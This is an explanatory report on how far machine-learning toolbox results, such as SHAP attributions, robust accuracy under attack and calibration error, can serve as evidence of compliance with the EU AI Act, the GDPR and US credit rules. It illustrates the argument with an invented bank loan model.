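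A common safeguard is to send the least confident predictions to a person. In the satellite experiment, setting aside the least confident tenth of the predictions improved the accuracy of the rest less and less as the clouds thickened, and eventually hardly at all, because many of the wrong predictions had high confidence. Lehmann and colleagues suggest basing such decisions on the network's internal activity instead, as some drift detectors do. The clouds were artificial and the networks' main weights were fixed, so the figures may not apply to a fully retrained system. They are still a good reason to test calibration under the conditions a system will face rather than rely on a figure from clean data.

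### Groups that a model serves badly

An average can also hide failures when the data haven't changed. The error analysis in Microsoft's Responsible AI Toolbox searches for groups of cases in which the model is wrong unusually often. It marks each test case as right or wrong, then fits a decision tree that predicts the errors from the features. Each branch of the tree describes a group and comes with two figures:

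$$\text{error rate} = \frac{\text{errors in the group}}{\text{cases in the group}}, \qquad \text{error coverage} = \frac{\text{errors in the group}}{\text{all errors}}$$

Suppose a loan model makes 100 errors on 1,000 applicants, and the tree isolates a group of 80 self-employed people under 30 with 32 of those errors. The group's error rate is 40 percent, four times the average, and it accounts for 32 percent of all errors. A group of five people with three errors has a higher rate, 60 percent, but correcting all three would remove only 3 percent of the errors.

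The developer can also pick one or two features and view the error rates as a grid, which suits a known concern such as age. The tree is more useful for finding groups that nobody thought to check. A search through many groups will turn up some that have high error rates by chance, so a developer should confirm the result on new data. Once the dashboard has identified a group, the developer can compare it with the rest of the data, view explanations from InterpretML or generate counterfactuals for individual cases. The suite also includes fairness measures and estimates of cause and effect. It doesn't correct the model, and it can only find groups that the recorded features describe.

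### What the survey of toolkits found missing

Pintz and colleagues surveyed uncertainty software as part of a German project on certifying AI. They examined 180 code repositories and found only 11 that counted as general toolkits for deep learning. Four of the 11 could produce uncertainty estimates but could not assess them. UQ360 had the widest range of methods and was one of the two toolkits with the most complete sets of metrics.

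It was also rather rigid, since many of its methods came with a fixed training procedure or network design, and most expected data in a table. The more general libraries Tensorflow Probability and Pyro could be fitted into almost any network but offered fewer ways to score the results. Pintz and colleagues wanted one toolkit that combined this flexibility with a wider choice of scores. They also wanted more methods for models that are already trained, since retraining can be expensive. They called for tools that trace uncertainty to its source, better guidance on which score to use, and interfaces that let uncertainty, robustness and fairness toolkits work together.

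They were also concerned about critical bugs in the code itself, which open source and automated tests don't always prevent. For safety-critical uses, they proposed systematic reviews and rewards for people who find errors.

UQ360 doesn't appear to have moved far in this direction. Pintz and colleagues described it as actively maintained in 2022, but in May 2026 IBM's page still listed Python 3.7 as the only supported version, which stopped receiving security fixes in 2023.

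## What the law and the standards ask for

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to measure accuracy and robustness but lets them decide how. None of its articles on these systems specifies an explanation method, an attack, a perturbation budget or a passing score. Lawmakers left these details to harmonised standards, and so far the EU has cited only one, on quality management, in its Official Journal.

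A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, or because Annex III of the Act lists its use. That list includes screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness, so the bank's loan model is high-risk. The bank's fraud model isn't, because Annex III exempts systems that detect financial fraud, even though criminals have more reason to attack it than to attack the loan model.

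### What the provider has to document

Before a high-risk system goes on the market or into use, its provider must write technical documentation that demonstrates compliance (Article 11 of the EU AI Act). Annex IV lists the minimum contents. The provider has to explain the system's general logic, what it is designed to optimise and the relevance of its parameters. It also has to describe its tests and test data, state which metrics it used for accuracy and robustness, and attach test logs and reports signed and dated by the people responsible. Finally, it must explain why the performance metrics suit the system.

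A bank could therefore report robust accuracy, calibration error or another metric, as long as it can defend the choice. Annex IV has no entry for the version of a testing library or the settings of an attack, both of which can change a robustness figure. A careful provider would include them in the test logs, but a provider could omit them and still cover every item in the annex.

The amended Article 11, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows smaller companies to provide the Annex IV information on a simplified form that the Commission must design. Outside assessors must accept the form, so its wording may determine how much a small company has to disclose about its tests.

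For most uses in Annex III, including credit scoring, the provider does the conformity assessment itself, with no outside check beforehand. Manufacturers of regulated products follow the procedure in their sector's law. Some of those laws let manufacturers skip outside assessment if they apply harmonised standards. The amended Article 43 allows this for a high-risk AI system only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover all the Act's technical requirements. Manufacturers won't be able to use that option until such documents exist for robustness and the other subjects not yet covered.

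Article 25 of the Act requires a company that supplies tools for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and technical help it will give. Suppliers who publish their tools under a free and open-source licence are exempt, so the requirement does not apply to the makers of ART and Captum. Recent versions of Alibi are no longer open source, so a bank that uses them to explain live loan decisions may need an agreement with the toolbox's current owner.

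### Explanations for users and for the people affected

Article 13 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers (the organisations that use them) to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested and that deployers can expect. They must also describe any features that help explain the output, but only "where applicable", so the Act doesn't clearly require a system to have such features.

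Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account, for example, "the interpretation tools and methods available". This is the closest the Act comes to mentioning the toolboxes. Overseers must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. An explanation tool could help them interpret the output but also lead them to trust it too much, as happened when data scientists in the study by Kaur and colleagues trusted charts they had misread.

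Article 86 gives the rejected loan applicant a right to an explanation. If a decision based on an Annex III system significantly affects her, and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer must give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right doesn't cover systems for critical infrastructure, and it applies only where no other EU law provides it. The article doesn't specify whether a "main element" is a feature with a large Shapley value, a condition in a rule or a change that would have reversed the decision.

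The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, imposes a similar duty, which a court has explained more specifically. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because the customer could not understand it.

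The court added that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is essentially the counterfactual explanation that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017. The words "actually applied" also seem to mean that the explanation must be faithful, since one that only sounds plausible would not describe the real procedure. The court did not say how to measure faithfulness. If a company objects that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

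American credit law is more detailed. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down an applicant must give the specific principal reasons or disclose the applicant's right to ask for them. It isn't enough to say that the applicant's score was too low. The official commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. It also describes two acceptable ways to pick the reasons from a credit score. The lender can choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either for applicants who only just passed or for all applicants.

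These are two baselines, and as with Shapley values, the choice can change the answer. Suppose a lender adds up points for each factor:

| | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 50 | 10 | 60 | 20 |
| Credit history | 30 | 45 | 15 | 42 | 12 |

By the first method, her main problem is her credit history, and by the second it is her income. With only two factors, the lender would probably tell her about both, but with thirty factors and room for four reasons, the choice of method could determine whether she hears about her income at all. The commentary accepts either method, and others that give similar results, so even this unusually specific rule lets the lender choose the baseline.

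### Robustness and cybersecurity in Article 15

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their life, but it doesn't define "appropriate". The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness, which suggests that the existing ones were not good enough to write into law.

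The article uses "robustness" in a narrower sense than the toolboxes do. Under its fourth paragraph, systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Backup systems can help achieve this. Systems that keep learning after release must also limit the risk that their biased outputs feed back into their training.

The fifth paragraph covers deliberate attacks, under cybersecurity. It lists poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to these. The list closely resembles the four types of attack in ART, if extraction and inference both count as attacks on confidentiality.

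In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) match the Act's terms to those used in machine-learning research. The Act's "robustness" corresponds to non-adversarial robustness, and its "cybersecurity" to adversarial robustness.

| Test | Researchers' term | Place in Article 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after a PGD attack | Adversarial robustness | Cybersecurity |
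| Accuracy on photographs with added fog | Robustness to corruption | Robustness |
| Accuracy after planted training examples | Resistance to poisoning | Cybersecurity |
| Accuracy on data from a new hospital | Robustness to distribution shift | Robustness |

A provider that reports its AutoAttack score under "robustness" has addressed the cybersecurity requirement but may not have addressed the robustness requirement. The two overlap somewhat, because the same weakness in a model can show up in both kinds of test. But they have separate standards, written by separate working groups, and an assessor will use the label on a result to decide which standard to check it against.

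The July 2026 amendments also confirm that a high-risk system covered by the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, complies with Article 15's cybersecurity requirement if it meets certain conditions in that law. One condition is that the manufacturer's declaration demonstrates the level of protection Article 15 requires, so the manufacturer still has to work out what that level is.

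### Robustness of what, and to what

The vagueness of Article 15 is not only bad drafting. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, argue that robustness isn't a fixed property of a system at all. An assessor first has to decide which aspect of performance should stay stable ("robustness of what") and which changes the system should withstand ("robustness to what"). One way to write this down is

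$$M(f, D) - M(f, g(D)) \le \tau$$

where $M$ is a measure of how well the model $f$ performs on test data $D$, $g$ is the change to the data and $\tau$ is the largest acceptable drop in performance. A provider needs all three before it can run a test with a pass or a fail. Article 15 supplies none of them.

The right $M$ depends on which mistakes matter. Tamponi and colleagues give the example of a filter that selects videos for children. It should have high precision, meaning that nearly everything it lets through is harmless, even if it also blocks some good videos. A shop trying to catch shoplifters may prefer high recall, meaning that the system misses few of them, even if it raises false alarms. A five-point drop in recall would therefore matter much more for the shop than for the video filter.

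The choice of $g$ can differ even between similar systems. Tamponi and colleagues compare two published studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. The first network detected kidney cancer in tissue samples, and its developers tested it with six adversarial attacks, each at three strengths. The second detected signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and its developers trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. A network's result on one of these tests gives little indication of how it would do on the other, even though both teams compared the area under the ROC curve before and after the change.

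According to Tamponi and colleagues, the Commission asked the standards bodies for concrete, verifiable specifications and at least a range of technical options from which providers can choose. In a report, the Commission's own research centre instead called for a small number of requirements that apply to all kinds of AI but are still "sufficiently prescriptive and clear". Tamponi and colleagues doubt that any standard can be both that general and that prescriptive. They propose general standards for terms and principles, more detailed ones for each field, and a shared repository to which providers could add new methods as the technology changes.

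The repository would help because a standard that named today's strongest attack would soon be out of date. But providers' contributions would be only informative, and following them would give no presumption of conformity. A general standard could still require adversarial test reports in every field to give enough detail for someone else to repeat the test, and leave only the acceptable drop in performance to the standards for fields such as medicine or banking.

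### What the ISO documents and the NIST framework fix

International standards bodies started on these questions before the EU did. The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. According to Tamponi and colleagues, Part 1 describes robustness as the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances, which no real system could satisfy if an assessor took it literally. It then sorts the ways to assess robustness into three groups:

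- **Statistical methods** measure how far performance drops compared with an unaltered test set. Robust accuracy and tests with artificial fog fit here.
- **Formal methods** prove that a property holds, as ART's interval certification does, but under restrictive assumptions.
- **Empirical methods** rely on trials, observation and expert judgement.

Part 1 also lists performance measures such as precision and recall, but it is an overview and doesn't set an acceptable drop in them. Part 2 covers formal methods, and Europe had not adopted it when Tamponi and colleagues wrote. They expected a planned Part 3 to cover adversarial robustness and distribution shift. The series covers only neural networks, so a bank that scores loans with decision trees or an Explainable Boosting Machine would find little in it written for its model.

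The European bodies have adopted Part 1 as a technical report, and following it does not give a presumption of conformity. Tamponi and colleagues call it the "existing harmonised standard" at one point, which is misleading.

The main document on explanations is ISO/IEC TS 6254. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government quality portal, Portail Qualité, lists it as published in 2025. The specification's stated scope is to describe methods that can meet the explainability aims of different groups, such as end users and policymakers, and to advise on where those methods apply in a system's life cycle. It may help a bank choose between an attribution and a counterfactual, but its stated scope doesn't include setting a minimum faithfulness score.

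In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Organisations that use it are supposed to assess whether their systems are, among other things, reliable, secure and explainable. Like the AI Act, the framework separates attacks from ordinary robustness, treating robustness as part of reliability and adversarial examples as a security concern. NIST deliberately leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable, so a company can follow the framework closely without committing to a threshold.

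### Why the dates moved

Most of the duties described above don't apply yet. Under the original Act, they would have started on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026, was published on 24 July and entered into force three days later, just before the first of the original deadlines.

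Lawmakers' reasons for the change included the "delayed preparation of standards" and member states' delays in setting up the authorities and assessment procedures that the Act requires. Without the change, companies would have had to prove compliance without knowing how it would be judged.

The delay also widens an existing exemption. A system already on the market on the new date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that launches a loan model in November 2027 could therefore run it unchanged for years without meeting Article 15. However, providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

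The right to an explanation in Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The new dates apply only to the chapter that defines high-risk systems and sets the duties of providers and deployers, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. But the right depends on a definition of "high-risk" that doesn't apply until December 2027, and the exemption for existing systems may also block it. For now, a rejected applicant would probably do better to rely on the GDPR and the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling.

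Machinery and aviation are treated separately. The Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. It must also take the AI Act's requirements into account when it makes new aviation rules, but the Act's technical requirements don't apply directly to aircraft.

### One finished standard and several drafts

The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas in which the Commission has asked for standards. Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity each have their own entry but explainability does not, so any requirements for explanation methods will probably appear under transparency or human oversight. The request covers providers' duties, not the right to an explanation in Article 86, so the standards are unlikely to define what counts as a meaningful explanation for a rejected applicant.

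CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, write these documents through a joint committee called JTC 21. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes EN 18286, a quality management standard, as the first published in support of the Act. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation in the Official Journal to 14 October.

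EN 18286 sets out how a company should organise its work on AI systems. The Commission wanted a new standard because the goals and definitions in the existing international one, ISO/IEC 42001, don't match the Act's. A provider that follows EN 18286 is presumed to meet the Act's requirements for quality management. This presumption doesn't cover the model itself, which could fail robustness tests even if the provider's testing procedures are excellent.

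The standards that matter most for the toolboxes are still drafts, and their numbers have changed. In older documents, prEN 18229-2 is the draft on accuracy and robustness ("pr" marks a draft). ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a listing by Serbia's standards institute, still uses that title and shows that the comment period closed in January 2026. By July 2026, the Luxembourg data sheet used the same number for the draft on transparency. The committee has evidently split the old draft in two. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists accuracy as Part 4. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the German standards body, lists robustness as Part 5, with a start date of 4 August 2026.

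| Subject | Document | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited in the Official Journal, October 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Sent out for public enquiry, May 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development, July 2026 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development, July 2026 |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | Draft |
| Robustness | prEN 18229-5 | Project begun, August 2026 |

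The cybersecurity draft is well ahead of the one on robustness. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date. The draft covers adversarial examples and is meant to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a technical solution achieves a given security objective. If the final text includes them, it could be the first standard for the Act that companies can use to judge the kind of result ART, Foolbox and CleverHans produce.

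A standard for robustness in the Act's own sense, which covers faults, fog and changing data, will take longer. EN 18286 took about a year to go from public enquiry to citation. At that pace, the robustness draft would have to go out for enquiry around the start of 2027 to be ready when the first high-risk duties apply. This may be possible if the drafters can reuse text from the old combined version, but the whole set was originally due in April 2025, so there is little reason for confidence.

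To speed up their work, the European standards bodies have decided that a draft which passes its public enquiry can skip the usual formal vote, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They then leave comments made during the enquiry for the next version of the standard. If an expert points out during the enquiry that a proposed robustness test is too weak, the test might therefore be published anyway and corrected later.

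Outsiders also find it hard to follow the drafting. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry after a complaint about the openness of the process and the mix of experts in JTC 21. The Commission sent a detailed reply in February 2026. Anjinho welcomed it in a letter but noted that important issues remained. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November Anjinho asked the Commission to make sure that the standards organisations work more transparently. Copyright also restricts access to finished standards. Tamponi and colleagues note that researchers often fall back on their own definitions as a result. The volunteers who maintain a free toolbox are in much the same position.

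## Whether a toolbox result is evidence of compliance

A provider can put any toolbox result it likes in the technical file of a high-risk system. The argument that such a result shows compliance needs five premises:

1. The metric measures the property that the law means.
2. Some level of it counts as enough, and the system reaches that level.
3. The tool computes the metric correctly.
4. The result holds for the whole system in its intended use.
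5. Someone other than the provider can check it.

A result that satisfied all five premises would work like the cylinder used to test toys for small parts. If one premise fails, the result may still be useful alongside other evidence, but it can't settle the question of compliance on its own.

### An invented credit-scoring system

Suppose a bank now uses a neural network instead of loan officers to decide who gets a loan. The network estimates each applicant's chance of repaying from 20 features, and the software refuses anyone below 80 percent. The bank earns €200 when a borrower repays and loses €800 when one doesn't, so it breaks even at 80 percent. The bank tests the network on 1,000 past borrowers, of whom 900 repaid, and puts three results in its technical file.

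| Result | Method | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution for one refused applicant | Kernel SHAP, compared with the average past borrower | Short credit history −0.12, debts −0.06, everything else −0.02 |
| Robust accuracy | ART's PGD attack, maximum-norm budget of 0.05, features scaled from 0 to 1 | 71 percent, down from 84 percent without an attack |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | 15 bins with equal numbers of borrowers | 0.03 |

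The three attributions add up to −0.20, the gap between the applicant's score of 0.70 and the average of 0.90.

### The metric measures the property the law means

Article 86 of the AI Act entitles the refused applicant to an explanation of the main elements of the decision, and the bank would like to offer her its attributions. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) tried to measure how well explanation methods suit the Act. They scored ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as whether a method names only features that influenced the output and whether it gives similar inputs similar explanations. All ten work on any kind of model, and they include SHAP, LIME, anchors, the contrastive explanations method (CEM) and DiCE, which generates counterfactuals. A legal expert on the team worked out which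 properties each article requires.

The properties fall into three groups, which are faithfulness, robustness and complexity. For each group $p$ that an article requires, the method's score is a weighted average of its marks $m_s$, divided by 5. The overall score $S$ is the plain average over the $n$ required groups:

$$w_p = \frac{\sum_{s} \lambda_s\, m_s/5}{\sum_{s} \lambda_s}, \qquad S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p} w_p$$

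The weight $\lambda_s$ is 1 for a mandatory property, 0.75 for a preferable one and 0.5 for a partial requirement. For Article 86, SHAP gets 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for complexity, which average 0.80. A method scores zero if it is the wrong type for the article, for example if it describes only the whole model when the article concerns a single decision.

| Provision | First | Second | Third |
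|---|---|---|---|
| Article 86 (explaining a decision) | SHAP, 0.80 | Anchors, 0.68 | RuleSHAP, 0.67 |
| Articles 13 and 14 (instructions and oversight) | SHAP, 0.84 | RuleSHAP, 0.70 | PDP, 0.65 |
| Article 11 and Annex IV (documentation) | SHAP, 0.76 | RuleSHAP, 0.73 | PDP, 0.70 |

RuleSHAP uses SHAP values to learn a set of rules. A partial dependence plot (PDP) charts the average prediction as one feature varies. The same formula gives CEM, DiCE and RuleSHAP equal scores for Article 86.

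The ranking depends heavily on judgement. Sovrano and colleagues used ChatGPT to generate the first marks, then changed every one after reviewing the literature. They found that raising or lowering the legal weights by up to 0.2 didn't change the leading methods, but they didn't vary the marks in the same way. SHAP's two top marks for faithfulness are based on exact Shapley values, but the bank uses an approximation. If those marks dropped from 5 to 4 and its stability mark from 4 to 2, SHAP would score 0.64 for Article 86 and fall behind anchors.

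Sovrano and colleagues warn that the scores are meant to help people choose promising methods and are not proof of legal compliance. A method can also score well without answering the question a court is asking. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the court suggested that a counterfactual explanation might be enough. SHAP ranks above DiCE even though, of the two, only DiCE produces such explanations.

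The evidence is more direct on the American duty to give the principal reasons for refusing credit. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner and Spiess (2023) worked with FinRegLab, a non-profit research centre, on data from a US credit bureau. They selected 3,000 credit-card applicants whom a model would have refused and collected the four features that each explanation tool identified as the main drivers of each refusal. Five technology companies supplied these lists, and the researchers added lists from four open-source versions of SHAP and LIME.

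Nobody knew the true reasons, so the researchers tested the answers in two indirect ways. First, they looked for another applicant with nearly the same values for the four named features. If the model accepted that applicant, something besides those features must have mattered. Second, they changed the four features, mostly for the better, and measured the effect on the predicted risk of default. The table gives average results for the more complex models, which used hundreds of features.

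| Source of the four features | Look-alikes accepted | Change in predicted default risk | Refusals overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest contributions towards refusal | 4% | −4 points | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| Random choice | 33% | 0 points | 2% |

LIME did better on a simple logistic regression model, where the model accepted 18 percent of its look-alikes, compared with 9 percent for SHAP.

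These results are good evidence that some attributions identify features closely related to a refusal. However, a tool can pass the look-alike test even if the features it names are only correlated with the ones the model uses. The credit bureau also required the researchers to hide some feature names, so they couldn't test the wording an applicant would read.

The companies also had to propose changes that would win each applicant approval within a year, which was much harder. For the complex neural network, their proposals succeeded for an average of 27 percent of applicants. The most successful tool reached 73 percent, but it proposed an average of 538 changes per person. For about a third of applicants, a company's reasons for the refusal and its proposed changes had no feature in common, so a list of reasons can't also serve as advice on how to get the loan.

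The companies in this experiment had an incentive to give good answers, while a bank that expects a refused applicant to sue has different incentives. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, call the first situation cooperative and the second adversarial. They argue that in an adversarial situation the bank can choose the explanation method, its settings, the comparison data and even which of several equally accurate models to use. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94 percent of predictions but had different SHAP explanations for a case on which they agreed. A bank could therefore, without falsifying anything, pick the explanation that is hardest to challenge.

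Bordt and colleagues were writing about a draft of the AI Act that did not yet contain Article 86, but their point about incentives applies to that article too. A standard could fix the method, settings and baseline in advance. This would stop the bank from choosing a convenient explanation, but it wouldn't make the prescribed explanation the true one. Bordt and colleagues argue that no single true reason exists for a complicated model's decision.

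The bank's robust accuracy figure has a more basic problem, which becomes clear when the test results are broken down by outcome.

| Correct decisions | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, among the 900 who repaid | 780 | 685 |
| Refused, among the 100 who defaulted | 60 | 25 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 71% |

The attack reversed 130 correct decisions. In 95 of them, it turned a good borrower's approval into a refusal, which no applicant would falsify a form to achieve. The other 35 are more worrying, because they reduce the share of defaulters whom the network refuses from 60 to 25 percent. The overall robust accuracy does not show this drop. A model that approved everyone would have a robust accuracy of 90 percent, which is higher than that of the bank's network.

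The perturbation budget is also unrealistic. It allows a small change to every feature, including credit records that applicants can't edit, but doesn't allow an applicant to double her stated income. Even a better-designed attack would address the cybersecurity part of Article 15, not the robustness part.

Calibration is closer to what the bank needs to know, because the bank's cut-off makes sense only if events given a probability of 80 percent happen about 80 percent of the time. Article 15 doesn't mention calibration, so the bank would have to argue that it is part of accuracy.

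### Some level counts as enough

The AI Act sets no passing score for any of the bank's three results, and the scores from Sovrano and colleagues don't provide one. The lowest possible mark on their scale is 1 out of 5, so a method with none of the required properties would still score 0.20. SHAP's score of 0.80 for Article 86 therefore doesn't mean that SHAP is 80 percent compliant.

An assessor can judge compliance without a fixed threshold, but another assessor may reach a different decision. Regulators had already approved many medical devices that use machine learning when Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues surveyed the field in *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2022), although the rules for those devices contained almost nothing specific to machine learning. Approval depended strongly on how the auditing body interpreted the law, and evaluations varied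 in method and rigour. Petersen and colleagues also doubt that there will ever be a universal procedure for building a safe and robust system.

The bank can work out a limit of its own from the consequences of an error. If applicants with a score of 80 percent in fact repay 77 percent of the time, the bank's expected result on each of their loans is

$$0.77 \times 200 - 0.23 \times 800 = -30$$

or a loss of €30. The bank might decide that it can tolerate €20, which corresponds to an error of two percentage points at the cut-off. This is more useful than a limit on the ECE, which averages over all borrowers, including the many whose scores are far from the cut-off.

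However, a limit based on the bank's losses protects only the bank. If the network underestimates applicants' chances of repaying by the same amount, it refuses some who deserve a loan. The Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, so the bank would also need a limit on wrongful refusals, and probably a separate one for each group that might be treated unfairly.

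The FinRegLab experiment suggests a minimum standard for attributions. If the four features a tool names are no better than four random ones, the tool has failed under any reading of the law. On the complex models, LIME beat random features in only 78 percent of the look-alike comparisons and 56 percent of the others. A bank could run the same test on its own model. Passing would rule out a useless explanation but would not show that the explanation was good enough.

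### The tool computes the metric correctly

AttackBench showed that the same attack can be much weaker in one library than in another. Explanation tools can also mislead, even when their code is correct. Two of the SHAP versions in the FinRegLab experiment ranked features by the size of their contribution and ignored its direction, so a "reason for refusal" could be a feature that had counted in the applicant's favour. For these versions, the complex models accepted roughly 19 percent of the look-alikes, compared with 4 percent when the ranking accounted for direction.

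In a 2022 circular, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) reminded lenders that they must validate the accuracy of such methods, though it didn't specify how. It withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). Lenders still have to give reasons, because that duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself. Two organisations sued on 29 October over the bureau's decision to remove or narrow three protections in Regulation B, which sets out the Act's detailed rules (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

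Safety-critical industries vet their tools through a process called tool qualification, and the amount of work required depends on the harm a fault in the tool could cause. A compiler, which turns source code into a program, can introduce an error into the product, while a testing tool can only miss an existing one.

In aviation, tool qualification is part of a wider system of approval. Vidot and colleagues explain that the European regulator accepts the industry's software standard, DO-178C, as a means of compliance, an agreed way to show that a product meets the rules. Its companion document, DO-330, covers tools. A manufacturer must qualify a tool that replaces or automates a step required by DO-178C if nobody checks the tool's output. Cars and industrial equipment have similar arrangements.

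| Field | Standard | Likely category for an attack library | What the user has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | DO-330 | Level 5, the least demanding; level 4 if good results replace other checks on the most critical software | That this version does what the project needs, in the setting where it runs; at level 4, also how its developers specified and tested it |
| Cars | ISO 26262 | Confidence level 1, 2 or 3, depending on how likely the team is to notice an error the tool has missed | Nothing more at level 1; otherwise evidence such as tests of the tool or a record of reliable use |
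| Industrial safety | IEC 61508 | Class T2, for tools that can miss a fault but not create one | What the tool does, how far the project relies on it and how it could fail |

In the car industry, a team that runs two independent attack libraries and compares their results may be able to justify a less demanding level, because it is more likely to notice if either library fails.

Open-source software can be qualified. At level 5 in aviation, the user can do all the work without records from the tool's developers. Level 4 would be harder for a library such as Foolbox or ART if its volunteers hadn't kept formal specifications. Qualification covers one version of a tool for one use, so a general claim that a toolbox "is qualified" would mean little. The company that made the qualification records usually keeps them, so an assessor would have to ask for them.

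The bank doesn't have to follow any of these standards, and the AI Act has no equivalent requirement for testing tools. But the bank can still apply the basic idea by trying its tools on problems with known answers. For example, in the section on adversarial robustness, the smallest change that flips the linear fraud model's decision on one payment is exactly 0.075. The bank's attack should fail on that payment with a budget of 0.07 and succeed with 0.08. For a model that adds up weighted features, the correct attribution for each feature is its weight multiplied by its value minus its average, and Kernel SHAP should reproduce it.

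A similar test shows that the bank's ECE of 0.03 could be almost entirely noise. The software randomly decides whether each of the 1,000 borrowers "repays", using the probability that the network stated. The network is therefore perfectly calibrated for these simulated outcomes. But because each bin contains only about 67 people, the ECE is still typically about 0.025, barely below the bank's real figure.

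The data also include too few borrowers near the cut-off to check the two-point limit there. In a bin of 67 people with scores near 80 percent, the margin of error is about ten points either way. To reduce it to two points, the bank would need about 1,500 borrowers near the cut-off.

### The result holds for the whole system in its intended use

The bank tested a neural network, but the network is only part of the system that decides applications. Suppose the software automatically refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy, whatever the network's score. Blattner and Spiess mention such a rule as a reason for refusal that doesn't come from the model. If the refused applicant has a recent bankruptcy, Kernel SHAP may correctly attribute the network's poor score to her short credit history, but the software refused her because of the bankruptcy.

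The surrounding system can also be safer than the model. If the bank confirms applicants' incomes with their employers, some of the 35 defaulters who got past the network in the attack would probably fail that check. Testing the network alone would then overstate how easily the system can be deceived.

The test data also limits the results. The bank knows who repaid only among people it lent to, so everyone in the test had already satisfied a loan officer. The network will score all applicants. Its calibration for people the officers would have rejected is unknown, and the bank can't measure it from its own records unless it lends to some of them.

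Petersen and colleagues cite a medical system that diagnosed hip fractures mainly from patients' characteristics and hospital procedures, almost regardless of the X-ray. Such a system could do well in tests at one hospital and fail at another with different procedures. Aviation regulators try to prevent such failures by requiring a system to work safely under all foreseeable operating conditions. Vidot and colleagues point out that nobody can describe in words every way a runway might look, so developers train the software on a huge number of images. The developers then have to define the operating conditions and show that the images represent them. For the bank, this would mean stating which loans, applicants and economic conditions its 1,000 borrowers represent.

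Even a thorough test can become outdated. In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, Marino and Lane (2026) argue that modern AI systems change so often that a system is likely to have changed by the time human assessors finish evaluating it. They propose software that would check a system continuously and repair any breach of the rules. This software is still a design, and most of the hard parts have yet to be built.

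The problem seems less severe for a credit model, because the bank can freeze the network and repeat the tests before each update. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) make a similar simplification in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper from a group that includes aviation, railway and car companies. They consider only systems that finish learning before they enter service, which they regard as a reasonable first step towards certification.

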